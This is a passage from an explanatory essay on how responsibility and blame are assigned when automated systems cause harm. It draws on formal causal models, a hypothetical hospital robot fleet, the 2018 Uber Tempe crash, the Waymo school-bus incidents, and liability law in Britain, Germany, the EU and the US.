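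If no chain of arrows in a causal diagram leads from a person's actions to the outcome, that person cannot be accountable for it. Kacianka and Pretschner compare three designs for a self-driving test car with a safety driver on board. In the first, the driver can take over at any time. In the second, the software can override the driver. In the third, the driver has no influence on the car, so no rule can fairly make the driver accountable for a collision. Anyone can see this from the diagram before the car leaves the factory.

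According to their earlier paper, a person is responsible for a component if they are informed about it and can take some action to correct it. By this test, the operator is responsible for robot 7 if the request was visible on the screen and the console had a command to lock the wheels, but is not responsible for the robot that bruised a patient's foot.

A model also depends on which definition of accountability the deployer uses. In one scheme that companies use to assign tasks, exactly one person is accountable for each decision. In a definition from psychology, people need only believe that someone may evaluate them, even if no log exists. Kacianka and Pretschner think engineers should support any of these definitions but state which one they mean, because the choice determines what the system has to record. A hospital that drew the model first could see which data it needs.

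### Degrees of responsibility

So far, conduct either is a cause or isn't. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No single vote made a difference, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote was a cause. They therefore ask how many other things would have to change before one person's conduct became decisive. If that number is *k*, the person's degree of responsibility is

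1/(*k* + 1)

In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before one more switch changed the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, switching any one winning vote would change the result, so each winning voter's degree is 1. Someone who was not a cause has a degree of 0.

Suppose the hospital puts a repaired robot back into service if at least two of three technicians sign a form. All three sign, and the brake fails. The robot would still have gone out if one of them had refused. A technician's signature would have been decisive only if one of the other two had refused, so each technician has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If only two had signed, each would have a degree of 1.

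These numbers are not shares of a total. The three technicians' degrees add up to 1.5, and in the ramp accident the worn brake and the order of the answers each have a degree of 1. A hospital should not use these numbers to set penalties either, because a manager could lower everyone's degree of responsibility by adding names to the form. If the hospital had required three signatures out of five and got all five, each technician's degree would fall to 1/3, although nobody would have looked at the brake any more carefully.

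Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected given what they knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, while each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. They add that what a person should have known may matter more than what they did know. On that standard, a technician can't escape blame by not reading the inspection report. Still, a manager who knowingly sends out a robot with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a collision would have a degree of blame of only about 0.01. Tibebu and Shemtaga's foreseeability bound had the same fault. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that they leave out a person's intentions and alternatives, both of which moral blame requires.

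The result also depends on what the modeler chooses to include. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. In a model that contains only the two throws and the broken bottle, both throws are causes. If the model also includes whose rock hit the bottle, only Suzy's throw is a cause. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refinement that considers what is normal, because people are more likely to see something unusual as a cause. In a hospital where every operator takes requests in order, a committee may therefore notice the brake and overlook the order in which the operator took requests.

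### Having a better option, and having no excuse

An operator follows some policy through the shift, such as "first come, first served", rather than making one isolated choice. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) defines responsibility for such policies, which it calls strategies, in the same sense as in the realizability check. The operator's surroundings, including the robots, also follow a strategy, and the specification limits which strategies they may follow. LTLf is linear temporal logic for runs that end, as a shift does.

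Let *s* be the operator's strategy and *e* the strategy that the surroundings in fact followed. The operator is

- **passively responsible** for a harm if it happened under *s* and *e*, but some other strategy *s′* would have avoided it against the same *e*
- **inexcusably** passively responsible if, in addition, *s′* dominates *s*, which means that *s′* avoids the harm against every permitted behaviour of the surroundings against which *s* avoids it
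- **actively responsible** if *s* leads to the harm whatever the surroundings do, and the harm was not inevitable.

Their example is a robot that looks after a plant that needs water exactly once a day. The robot waters it in the morning, and it rains in the evening. The robot is passively responsible for the overwatering, because the plant would have had the right amount of water if the robot had done nothing. But the robot has an excuse, because doing nothing would have failed on a dry day and so doesn't dominate the strategy it chose.

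De Giacomo and colleagues consider inexcusable responsibility the most useful of these notions, with good reason. They call a strategy "best-effort" if no other strategy does at least as well in all permitted surroundings and better in some. Such a strategy always exists, and anyone who follows one is never inexcusably responsible. A duty to answer every request in three minutes may therefore be impossible to fulfil, but it is always possible to avoid inexcusable responsibility. In that limited sense, the standard respects the principle that "ought implies can".

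A computer can apply these definitions, though the work may be enormous. The paper gives the worst cases for applying them to a recorded run:

| Type of responsibility | As the description of the harm grows | As the specification of the surroundings grows | As the strategy and the log grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | Polynomial |
| Inexcusable | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | Polynomial |
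| Active | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | Polynomial |

Polynomial growth is manageable, so a shift with thousands of log entries is not a problem. PSPACE-complete problems need only a moderate amount of memory, but every known method can take exponentially long. For 2EXPTIME, the time can grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, which is 256 for *n* = 3, 65,536 for *n* = 4 and over four billion for *n* = 5. These are worst cases, and the authors have not built a program to test typical ones. The hospital should still keep its specification short and separately check the few clauses that matter to a decision.

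### The robot on the ramp

Whether the hospital's operator has an excuse depends on what the robots' specification guarantees. Suppose it contains three guarantees:

1. A robot with an ordinary request harms nobody while it waits.
2. A robot with an urgent request harms nobody for the first three minutes.
3. A robot harms nobody once the operator has resolved its request.

At 10:01:00 the operator can take robot 4 or robot 7 first, and each takes two minutes. If the operator takes robot 7 first, it is secure by 10:03:00, half a minute before its guarantee runs out. Robot 4 waits safely until 10:05:00, and no patient gets hurt as long as the robots stay within their specification. Taking the urgent request first therefore dominates taking the requests in order, and the operator who took them in order is inexcusably responsible.

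Without the first guarantee, the maker might have programmed robots with ordinary requests to try their route again after four minutes. If the operator takes robot 7 first, robot 4 may set off at 10:04:00 and hit someone. If the operator takes robot 4 first, robot 4 is safe by 10:03:00, and robot 7's brake might hold until 10:05:00. The remaining guarantees therefore allow a case in which order of arrival harms nobody and "urgent first" harms someone. Neither order dominates the other, so the operator has an excuse.

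In both versions, the operator saw the same screen, made the same choice and injured the same patient. The versions differ only in one sentence of the robot's specification, which the maker wrote and the hospital accepted. The specification determines what the operator can fairly be held responsible for, so an operator's lawyer should ask for it before asking for the log.

The other two guarantees matter because the definition allows the surroundings to react to the operator's choice in any way that the specification doesn't forbid. Without the second guarantee, the operator could be excused under the definition because a brake might fail at once if they attended to robot 7 but hold all morning if they attended to robot 4. Nobody would accept that excuse in practice, so engineers have to rule out such cases explicitly.

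A committee should treat the formal result as a criticism of the operator only if two further conditions hold. First, the operator must have known the guarantees. The definition assumes this, but an operator who hasn't been told that waiting robots stay put may sensibly fear leaving one in a corridor. Second, the operator must have been free to choose. Under the contract described earlier, taking robot 7 first would have meant missing robot 4's deadline. An operator who obeyed that contract has a good answer to the committee, and whoever approved the contract has to explain why it made no exception for urgent requests. A simple fix is to put urgent requests first and not count the time they take against the operator's other deadlines.

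### Judging with hindsight

The committee also has to compare the two orders as they stood at 10:01:00, when nobody knew how long the brake would hold. De Giacomo and colleagues' definition does this because it covers every permitted behaviour of the surroundings. But their test for a recorded run relies on a theorem in which the recorded events are first added to the assumptions, and this can change the answer.

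In the version without the first guarantee, the record shows that order of arrival ended in a collision. Order of arrival therefore fails in all surroundings that fit the record, while "urgent first" succeeds in some. "Urgent first" now dominates, so the operator is no longer excused, despite knowing no more than before. The same thing happens whenever a choice turned out badly and some alternative might have turned out well. In such cases the test contradicts the definition, which is fairer.

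The hospital can avoid the problem by checking strategies before anyone gets hurt. The paper has a separate test for this, which uses no record and checks whether a strategy could ever make someone inexcusably responsible. If the hospital had applied it to "first come, first served" before the robots arrived, it would have learned that the rule was indefensible under the full specification and could have changed it.

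### What the calculation leaves out

De Giacomo and colleagues analyse one agent at a time, treating everyone else as part of the environment, and leave several agents to future work. Their analysis can therefore show that the operator has an excuse, but it can't identify the maker or the manager as responsible. If there are two operators, both may have an excuse under this analysis. Suppose two urgent requests arrive together and both operators take the same one. Either could have taken the other request, but if both had switched, the result would have been just as bad, so neither had a dominating choice. A rota would have prevented the accident, but the analysis leaves out the manager who could have written one.

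The paper also assumes that the history is fully observable. If the hospital's log shows that robot 7 sent an urgent request, but not whether the console displayed it as urgent, the committee can't tell whether the operator could have followed "urgent first" as a strategy. The definition for recorded runs holds a person responsible if *some* behaviour consistent with the record would make them responsible. Gaps in the record are therefore dangerous, because each missing entry allows more possible behaviours and makes it easier to find the person responsible. A committee considering a sanction should require the result to hold for *every* possibility that the record leaves open.

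Gaps in the logs are sometimes deliberate. The maker may store the robots' logs on its own servers while the hospital stores the console's, and each has a reason to delete entries that reflect badly on it. Kacianka and colleagues ask how anyone can ensure the accountability of the accountability system itself, but don't answer the question. One partial solution is to send a digital fingerprint of each hour's log to an outsider, such as an insurer or inspector, as soon as the hour ends, so that any later change can be detected. The fingerprint can't show that the software failed to record an event, so the hospital also needs a contractual right to copy the maker's logs, and the operator needs a right to see both sets.

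Causal responsibility is only a precondition for blame. Unlike the ResQu share, these definitions apply to a single accident, but they leave out fatigue and the few seconds an operator may have to compare two requests. Cranefield and Oren also object that accountability should depend on whether performance was good enough, not on whether it was the best possible. If a taxi driver estimates 20 to 30 minutes for a trip and takes 25, the passenger has no complaint, even if 20 was possible. By that standard, an operator who usually puts urgent requests first and once overlooks a label in a busy minute may have done the job adequately. The formal result would still be "inexcusable", which is a stronger judgement than the mathematics supports.

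### After the operator has explained

Cranefield and Oren divide the accountability process into phases of information, debate and judgement, which correspond to the parts of Bovens's definition. Few people could make sense of the whole trace, so handing it over doesn't complete the first phase. The operator should begin with a short explanation, and the committee can then ask for more detail. In the debate, the committee should ask "what if" as well as "why". For the ramp accident, it might ask what the operator would have done if robot 7's request had flashed red.

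The judgement can lead to four kinds of remedy, which Cranefield and Oren take from work on public services. Redress corrects the failure, compensation pays for the harm, a sanction penalises whoever was responsible, and a guarantee of non-repetition uses new rules, training or monitoring to prevent a repeat. A forum may order remedies even if it finds no one liable. If the committee accepts that the operator was only following the contract, it should still have the contract changed and the brakes of the other 11 robots inspected.

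The remedy for one problem can cause another. Cranefield and Oren illustrate this with a fictional earthquake in which one operator supervises rescue robots and drones. After an obstacle missing from the map delays a delivery, the operator orders the drones to update their maps more often and postpones their maintenance to make time for the updates. A few days later, several drones stop working. The operator's supervisor asks the operator to account for the failure and finds that nobody had consulted a maintenance technician, so the supervisor makes consulting one compulsory.

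They also warn that each inquiry tends to add more procedure, and recommend aiming remedies at those who have shown they need them. At the hospital, putting urgent requests at the front of the queue would have protected this patient without adding work. The committee might be tempted instead to require a second person to approve the order in which operators answer requests, but that would slow down every answer, including the urgent ones.

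## Checking that blame does not fall on the nearest person

A committee can have a full record of an accident and still blame the wrong person. The operator is easy to find, was on duty, and was often the last human who could have prevented the harm. But months earlier, people in several offices may have made the decisions that put the operator in that position.

### Crumple zones and sinks

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people who work with automated systems can protect the technology in a similar way. When the system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, and the system and its makers keep their reputation.

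Her main cases are older than robot fleets. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control room's indicator showed only whether the valve had received the command to close, so the operators thought it was shut. They cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Both crews made serious mistakes, but the indicator had misled the plant's operators, and the autopilot had handed over the aircraft just as the speed readings failed, to pilots with little practice flying by hand at that height.

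*What's my role?* uses a related term, "liability sink", for an operator who takes the blame for a system's outputs without having created or, perhaps, understood them. Writers on medical AI have applied the term to doctors, who may be liable for harm whether they follow a program's bad advice or overrule its good advice.

Both terms describe a risk, and neither shows that a particular operator is innocent. The best-known death involving a self-driving car is a hard case for both.

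### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving. A paid safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is a US federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning fault. It reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras:

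| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as "other", standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | "Bicycle", at first standing still, then travelling along the next lane |
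| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | "Bicycle", directly ahead; the software suppresses braking for one second |
| 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and its earlier positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Whenever the type changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It tracked her for four seconds as she walked towards the car's path, but kept predicting that she would not be in the way.

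Uber's engineers had added the one-second suppression because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software did not alert the driver when the second began. If the maximum permitted braking could still prevent a crash when the second ended, the car would brake that hard. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually.

Without the lost second, the car might have stopped before reaching Herzberg, or hit her much more slowly. The recorded speeds imply that it was about 22 metres away when suppression began, and police tests of the road and brakes imply that it could have stopped in about 21. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so it might still have hit her.

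### What the driver could have done

Vasquez's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no such activity.

The road was lit and nothing blocked the driver's view. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. This is probably an underestimate, because the calculation seems to subtract the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time left before impact. A car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at full speed in the same time, so the driver could have started braking about a second later and still stopped in time.

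Vasquez therefore had the information, time and authority to prevent the death. She also had the competence, because she had completed a three-week course that included motorised dummies stepping into the road. Her role was real by the four conditions set out earlier, and she neglected it.

The NTSB's description of her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency is only partly convincing. Complacency might explain why a show seemed harmless to someone who had completed the same route 73 times. But starting a television show is a choice rather than a lapse of attention, and the NTSB itself calls the distraction deliberate.

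### What the company had removed

Vasquez was the last safeguard partly because Uber had taken away or neglected the others. It corrected most of this within a year, which makes the omissions easy to see:

| Safeguard | Before the crash | After the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking | Off while Uber's software drove | On |
| Emergency braking by Uber's software | Suppressed for a second; no hard braking just to soften a crash | Immediate, even if only to soften a crash |
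| Pedestrians away from crosswalks | Software did not expect them | Software expects them |
| Second employee in the car | Removed in autumn 2017 | Restored |
| Camera facing the driver | Supervisors rarely reviewed the video | A chime sounds and a supervisor gets a report |
| Safety department | None | Separate department with experienced staff |

Uber switched off the Volvo system because its own radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency and worked with Volvo on the commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk with its braking system switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But a British research centre tested the car with a dummy on a closed course and also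 found that it either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

The company removed the second employee, who had recorded unusual events on a laptop, after a new tablet made that task simpler. The change let the company run more cars, but it also left Vasquez with two tasks and nobody beside her who would have noticed the phone.

Uber knew about the dangers of jaywalkers and of drivers using their phones. It trained drivers to deal with jaywalkers, whom its software did not account for. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its managers caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Managers made spot-checks infrequently, and usually after a report of a violation, so nobody knows how many other drivers broke the rule. Uber encouraged drivers to report their own violations, but its written penalty for using a phone was dismissal, so they had good reason not to.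 It also had no record of checking Vasquez's videos, and had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

### Who answered for the death

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight and countermeasures against complacency; Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB does not rank blame, though a reader could easily take this order for a ranking. Under the NESS test described earlier, each necessary part of what happened is equally a cause.

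The criminal case had a narrower result. The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to another county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and sent the case back because the conflict of interest no longer existed. That reason is questionable, since a safety driver's natural defence is to blame the company. Fortune (2019) reported that Polk also wanted the police to investigate Vasquez further, and that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family.

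Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Billeaud and Snow in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, adds that the offence could become a misdemeanour if she completes the probation. It asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in her situation. No one could, but two to four seconds is longer than an instant, and she had a duty to watch the road long before then.

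The driver deserved blame, so Elish's term "moral crumple zone" fits her less well than it fits the operators at Three Mile Island. It fits the overall result better, because the driver had the least power over the test programme but was the only person to face a criminal charge, even though people above her had removed safeguards that might have saved Herzberg despite the driver's distraction.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

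A remote assistant has even less control than a safety driver. On 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed illegally, and nobody was hurt.

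These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Its account leaves out what the assistant could see, how old the picture was, and how long the assistant took to reply. The picture might have shown the flashing lights clearly, or a passing car might have hidden them. Without these facts, nobody can tell whether the assistant was careless.

Some of the design is already open to criticism. The question combines two, so "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals weren't active. A wrong "No" was also the more dangerous error, because it sent the car past children, while a wrong "Yes" would have kept an empty car waiting for a minute. The car was already in a safe position, and Waymo says that its software can reject advice. Whoever let a single "No" release the car should therefore also have to explain that choice.

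The mistake by the assistant in Michigan may explain one event, but it can't explain the whole series. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, had opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, after a news report of a similar event in Atlanta in September 2025. In December, a month before the assistant gave the wrong answer, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. Talk1370, an Austin radio station, reported that the NTSB had added another incident, from 25 March 2026, to its investigation.

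Two days after the preliminary account, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet published *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), although the NTSB had not determined this. The magazine later reported that Austin's school district had counted at least 19 incidents and that they had continued after the recall. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, and by then many readers will remember only the headline.

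In another case, a Waymo car in Santa Monica braked but hit a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the assistant, also in Novi, called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Both actions came after the impact, so neither could have caused it.

### How outsiders divide the blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to judge imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. If only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. If a human and a machine shared the car and both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

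People thus blame a machine less when there is also a human to blame. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient towards faulty software, and recommended that legislators set safety standards instead of leaving them to the courts. The crash in Tempe was a case of this kind, with errors by both the human and the machine. The study in which people blamed drivers for unavoidable crashes and the case of the dairy managers who blamed a worker for obeying a nearly perfect sensor also suggest that people readily blame the human.

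In *Why Is Artificial Intelligence Blamed More?* (2020), however, Joo-Wha Hong and colleagues found that people blamed an AI driver more than a human one for an accident. Awad and colleagues' cases with a single error also count against the claim that people always blame the human. The findings are compatible if people judge a machine harshly when it acts alone but excuse it when a person should have stopped it. If so, people would tend to blame the operator, who is by definition the person who should have stopped the machine.

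These experiments used short descriptions of single cars. People who read that an operator failed to stop a robot may not think of the other 11 robots unless the description mentions them. A hospital that publishes an account of an accident should therefore include what else the operator was dealing with.

Knowing the outcome also distorts judgement. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and told different groups different endings. People tended to think that the ending they were told had been likely all along, a tendency called hindsight bias. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey later found that people rated the same medical decision as worse if the patient died, a related effect called outcome bias.

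### Errors that the workplace produces

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) quotes the engineer Nancy Leveson's principle that "operator error is a product of the environment in which it occurs", so reducing errors requires changing that environment. Dobbe adds, citing the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, that hindsight draws attention to what the operator did wrong and away from what would have made sense in the circumstances.

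In Leveson's approach, anyone who controls a process, human or machine, needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and an accurate model of how it behaves. Accidents often happen when the model doesn't match the process. The assistant in Michigan could affect the car by answering the question. An investigator would still have to find out whether the picture showed the lights, and whether the assistant knew that "No" would make the car drive on.

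Dobbe also describes a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing its path. Tesla's first statement stressed that drivers must stay engaged. The NTSB acknowledged errors by both drivers, but found that the car's design had let its driver stop paying attention for long periods. It also found that Autopilot was not designed to identify a lorry crossing its path.

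Leveson's principle is good advice for preventing accidents, because Uber could dismiss every driver who used a phone and still have a car that wasn't programmed to allow for jaywalkers. But it goes too far as a theory of blame. The manager who removed the second employee also worked in an environment, with targets and competitors. If the environment excuses the driver, it also excuses the manager, and nobody can be held responsible for an accident.

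There is a good case for holding operators to duties they can meet. Herzberg had no say in Uber's test, and her safety depended on someone watching the road. Other safety drivers did the same dull job under the same conditions, and treating their effort as irrelevant would be unfair to those who kept watching. It is also condescending to regard trained adults as mere products of their workplace. Blaming an operator need not excuse anyone else because, as Baum and colleagues point out, responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided among people.

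### Telling misplaced blame from deserved blame

An investigator can look for evidence on five questions:

| Question | Sign that blame is misplaced | Sign that it is deserved |
|---|---|---|
| Could the operator have prevented the harm with what the screen or the view showed? | Too little information or time | Enough of both for an attentive person |
| Would competent colleagues have done the same? | Most would | Few would |
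| How did managers treat the same conduct when nobody got hurt? | They tolerated or rewarded it | They checked for it and corrected it |
| Did the operator choose to neglect the duty? | Overload, a slip or an ambiguous question | A deliberate distraction or a knowing shortcut |
| Does the verdict survive if the outcome is hidden? | No | Yes |

The answers can conflict. In Tempe, the time available and the television show count against Vasquez, while the unchecked videos count against Uber, which is a reason to blame both. This also affects the penalty, because an employer that has failed to enforce a rule for months has little standing to make an example of the first person whose violation ends in a death.

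Colleagues' behaviour is the easiest thing to get wrong, because people describe their own habits favourably. Records from before the accident are better evidence than interviews after it. Uber's cameras, for example, could have shown whether phone use was rare or routine among its drivers. The more common a violation is, the more it points to the job or its supervisors rather than to the person who committed it. But common practice doesn't excuse everything. Even if half the drivers had been watching television, each would still have known that the rules forbade it.

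Hiding the outcome from a reviewer takes more preparation. Vasquez's longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds. It came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road during her previous lap. A reviewer who saw only that lap would have condemned her conduct, so the verdict on her doesn't depend on knowing about the crash.

The invented hospital could run a similar test after the accident on the ramp. It could ask operators from another hospital to watch the console's recording up to 10:01:00, mixed in with recordings from uneventful shifts, and choose which robot to help. They would need the same contract and the same few seconds to decide. If most of them also chose robot 4, the committee should examine the screen and the contract. If nearly all chose robot 7, the committee should hear the operator's reasons before deciding whether blame is due.

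## Assigning liability and penalties in law

A hospital committee can retrain an operator or rewrite a contract, but courts and regulators have stronger powers to make someone pay the victim, punish someone, or take away a company's permission to run its robots. These measures often fall on different people or organisations. An insurer may compensate the victim of a crash even if no court convicts anyone, and a company may lose its licence even if none of its employees broke a rule.

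Most of the new law concerns vehicles on public roads. A delivery robot in a hospital corridor usually falls under older, more general laws on negligence, products and workplace safety.

### Who compensates the victim

Someone hurt by an ordinary car in Britain has to show that the driver was negligent before the driver's insurer pays. If software was driving, there may be no negligent driver. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* therefore makes the insurer liable for the damage when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or other public place. The victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective, and the vehicle doesn't have to be the only cause. This rule has been in force since 21 April 2021. The legal scholar James Goudkamp calls the Act by far the most significant British development in civil liability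 for automated vehicles.

The insurer can then recover its money from anyone else who was liable to the victim, such as the maker, so the insurer takes on the difficult lawsuit about software. It pays less if the victim was partly to blame. It can refuse an insured person's claim if its policy excludes accidents caused by that person's failure to install an update they knew was critical for safety, but it can't use that exclusion against a stranger the car hit.

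All this depends on whether the vehicle is "driving itself", which under the 2018 Act is true only if no individual is controlling it and it "does not need to be monitored".

On 3 September 2026, Uber and the British company Wayve began offering robotaxi rides in London, with a licensed driver behind the wheel. Transport for London approved up to 15 cars for a one-year supervised trial (Nordqvist, 2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*). The safety driver briefly took back control at a junction near Big Ben during one demonstration (The Straits Times, *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*).

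If these cars need someone to monitor them, they are not driving themselves in the legal sense, and the insurer's automatic liability does not apply. Anthony Gold Solicitors' *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) reaches this conclusion cautiously, because the answer depends on the car's operating mode and the driver's duties, not just on whether a safety driver is present. The 2018 Act also covers only vehicles officially listed as able to drive themselves safely and lawfully, an obstacle the firm doesn't discuss. A car allowed to carry passengers only with a safety driver is unlikely to qualify.

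Having a safety driver in one of these cars makes a crash less likely, but it also makes compensation harder to get. Suppose the car swerves into a cyclist too quickly for the driver to react. The driver was not negligent, so the cyclist has to prove that the software was defective or that one of the companies was careless. If the same car had been on the list and had needed no monitoring, the cyclist would only have had to prove that it caused the accident.

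The definition also affects remotely supervised cars. A car that is safe only while an employee watches it from a control room needs monitoring, so it falls outside the scheme, but one that drives alone and calls for help when it is stuck probably falls within it. Whether the operator watches or waits for calls determines what the operator can notice, and under this definition it may also determine whether a victim has to prove fault.

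#### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany avoids this difficulty because the registered keeper of a car is liable for the injuries it causes, whoever or whatever was driving. The keeper is exempt only in cases of force majeure. Since 2021, the German Road Traffic Act has allowed cars without drivers in approved areas, provided that each has a "technical supervisor", who must be a human able to switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously, but must respond when the vehicle signals a problem, and the vehicle must be able to stop safely by itself.

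The keeper must ensure that the supervisor's duties are carried out and must buy insurance that also covers the supervisor. A victim who sues the supervisor personally has to prove fault, but victims seldom need to sue the supervisor because the keeper is liable anyway. This arrangement is good for supervisors because the law gives them a narrow set of duties, and a victim's compensation doesn't depend on finding that the supervisor neglected those duties.

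#### Defective products in the European Union

A victim can also claim against the manufacturer. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not negligent. It expressly covers software, including updates under the manufacturer's control. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Robots already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules.

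Victims can rarely inspect a robot's software, so the directive lets a court order the maker to disclose evidence. If the maker refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that a defect is likely.

None of this helps a patient sue a hospital that merely uses the robot. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made such claims easier by letting courts presume, in certain cases, that a breach of duty had caused the harm. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against deployers therefore still depend on each country's negligence law.

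#### A jury divides the fault

The United States has no national liability law for self-driving cars. According to a law firm's overview in the National Law Review, rules vary by state, and victims sue people for negligence and manufacturers for defective designs or inadequate warnings. Some states also set high insurance minimums, such as over $5 million for driverless testing in California, Nevada and Arizona.

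In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami divided the fault for a fatal crash between Tesla and a driver who was supposed to be supervising its Autopilot system. George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019 when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides and seriously injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla owed its 33% share, about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

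Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, but an appeal court could still change the result.

The jury was right to hold Tesla partly at fault even though the driver, McGee, was obviously at fault too. But its percentages look more exact than they can be. No evidence could show that McGee was twice rather than three times as much at fault as Tesla, yet the higher ratio would have cut Tesla's share of the compensation by more than $10 million. The division also matters to victims because Florida makes each party pay only its own share. If a driver who bears two-thirds of the fault has no money, the victim is left with most of the loss.

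#### One bruised foot under three rules

In the hypothetical hospital, a robot bruised a patient's foot after the logistics manager ignored the manufacturer's warning about its sensors. Suppose a court would value the injury at €3,000.

Under a fault rule, the patient has to prove that someone was careless. Her best evidence is the warning in the manager's inbox. If her lawyer obtains it, the hospital pays as the manager's employer. If the manager has deleted it, the lawyer may turn to the operator, because it is easier to prove that the operator was looking at a different robot than to prove what the manager knew. The hospital would still pay. A fault rule can therefore give a victim a reason to accuse the operator even when nobody expects the operator to pay.

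Under strict liability for products, the patient has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect injured her. This example assumes that the revised directive covers the robot. The maker will point to its advice to keep the robots away from wheelchairs, but according to a recital to the directive, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The hospital's carelessness doesn't reduce her claim either. The maker pays her €3,000 and can then seek a contribution from the hospital. If the court held the hospital 70% responsible, the maker would get back €2,100. Under Florida's rule, the patient would have to collect €900 from the maker and €2,100 from the hospital herself.

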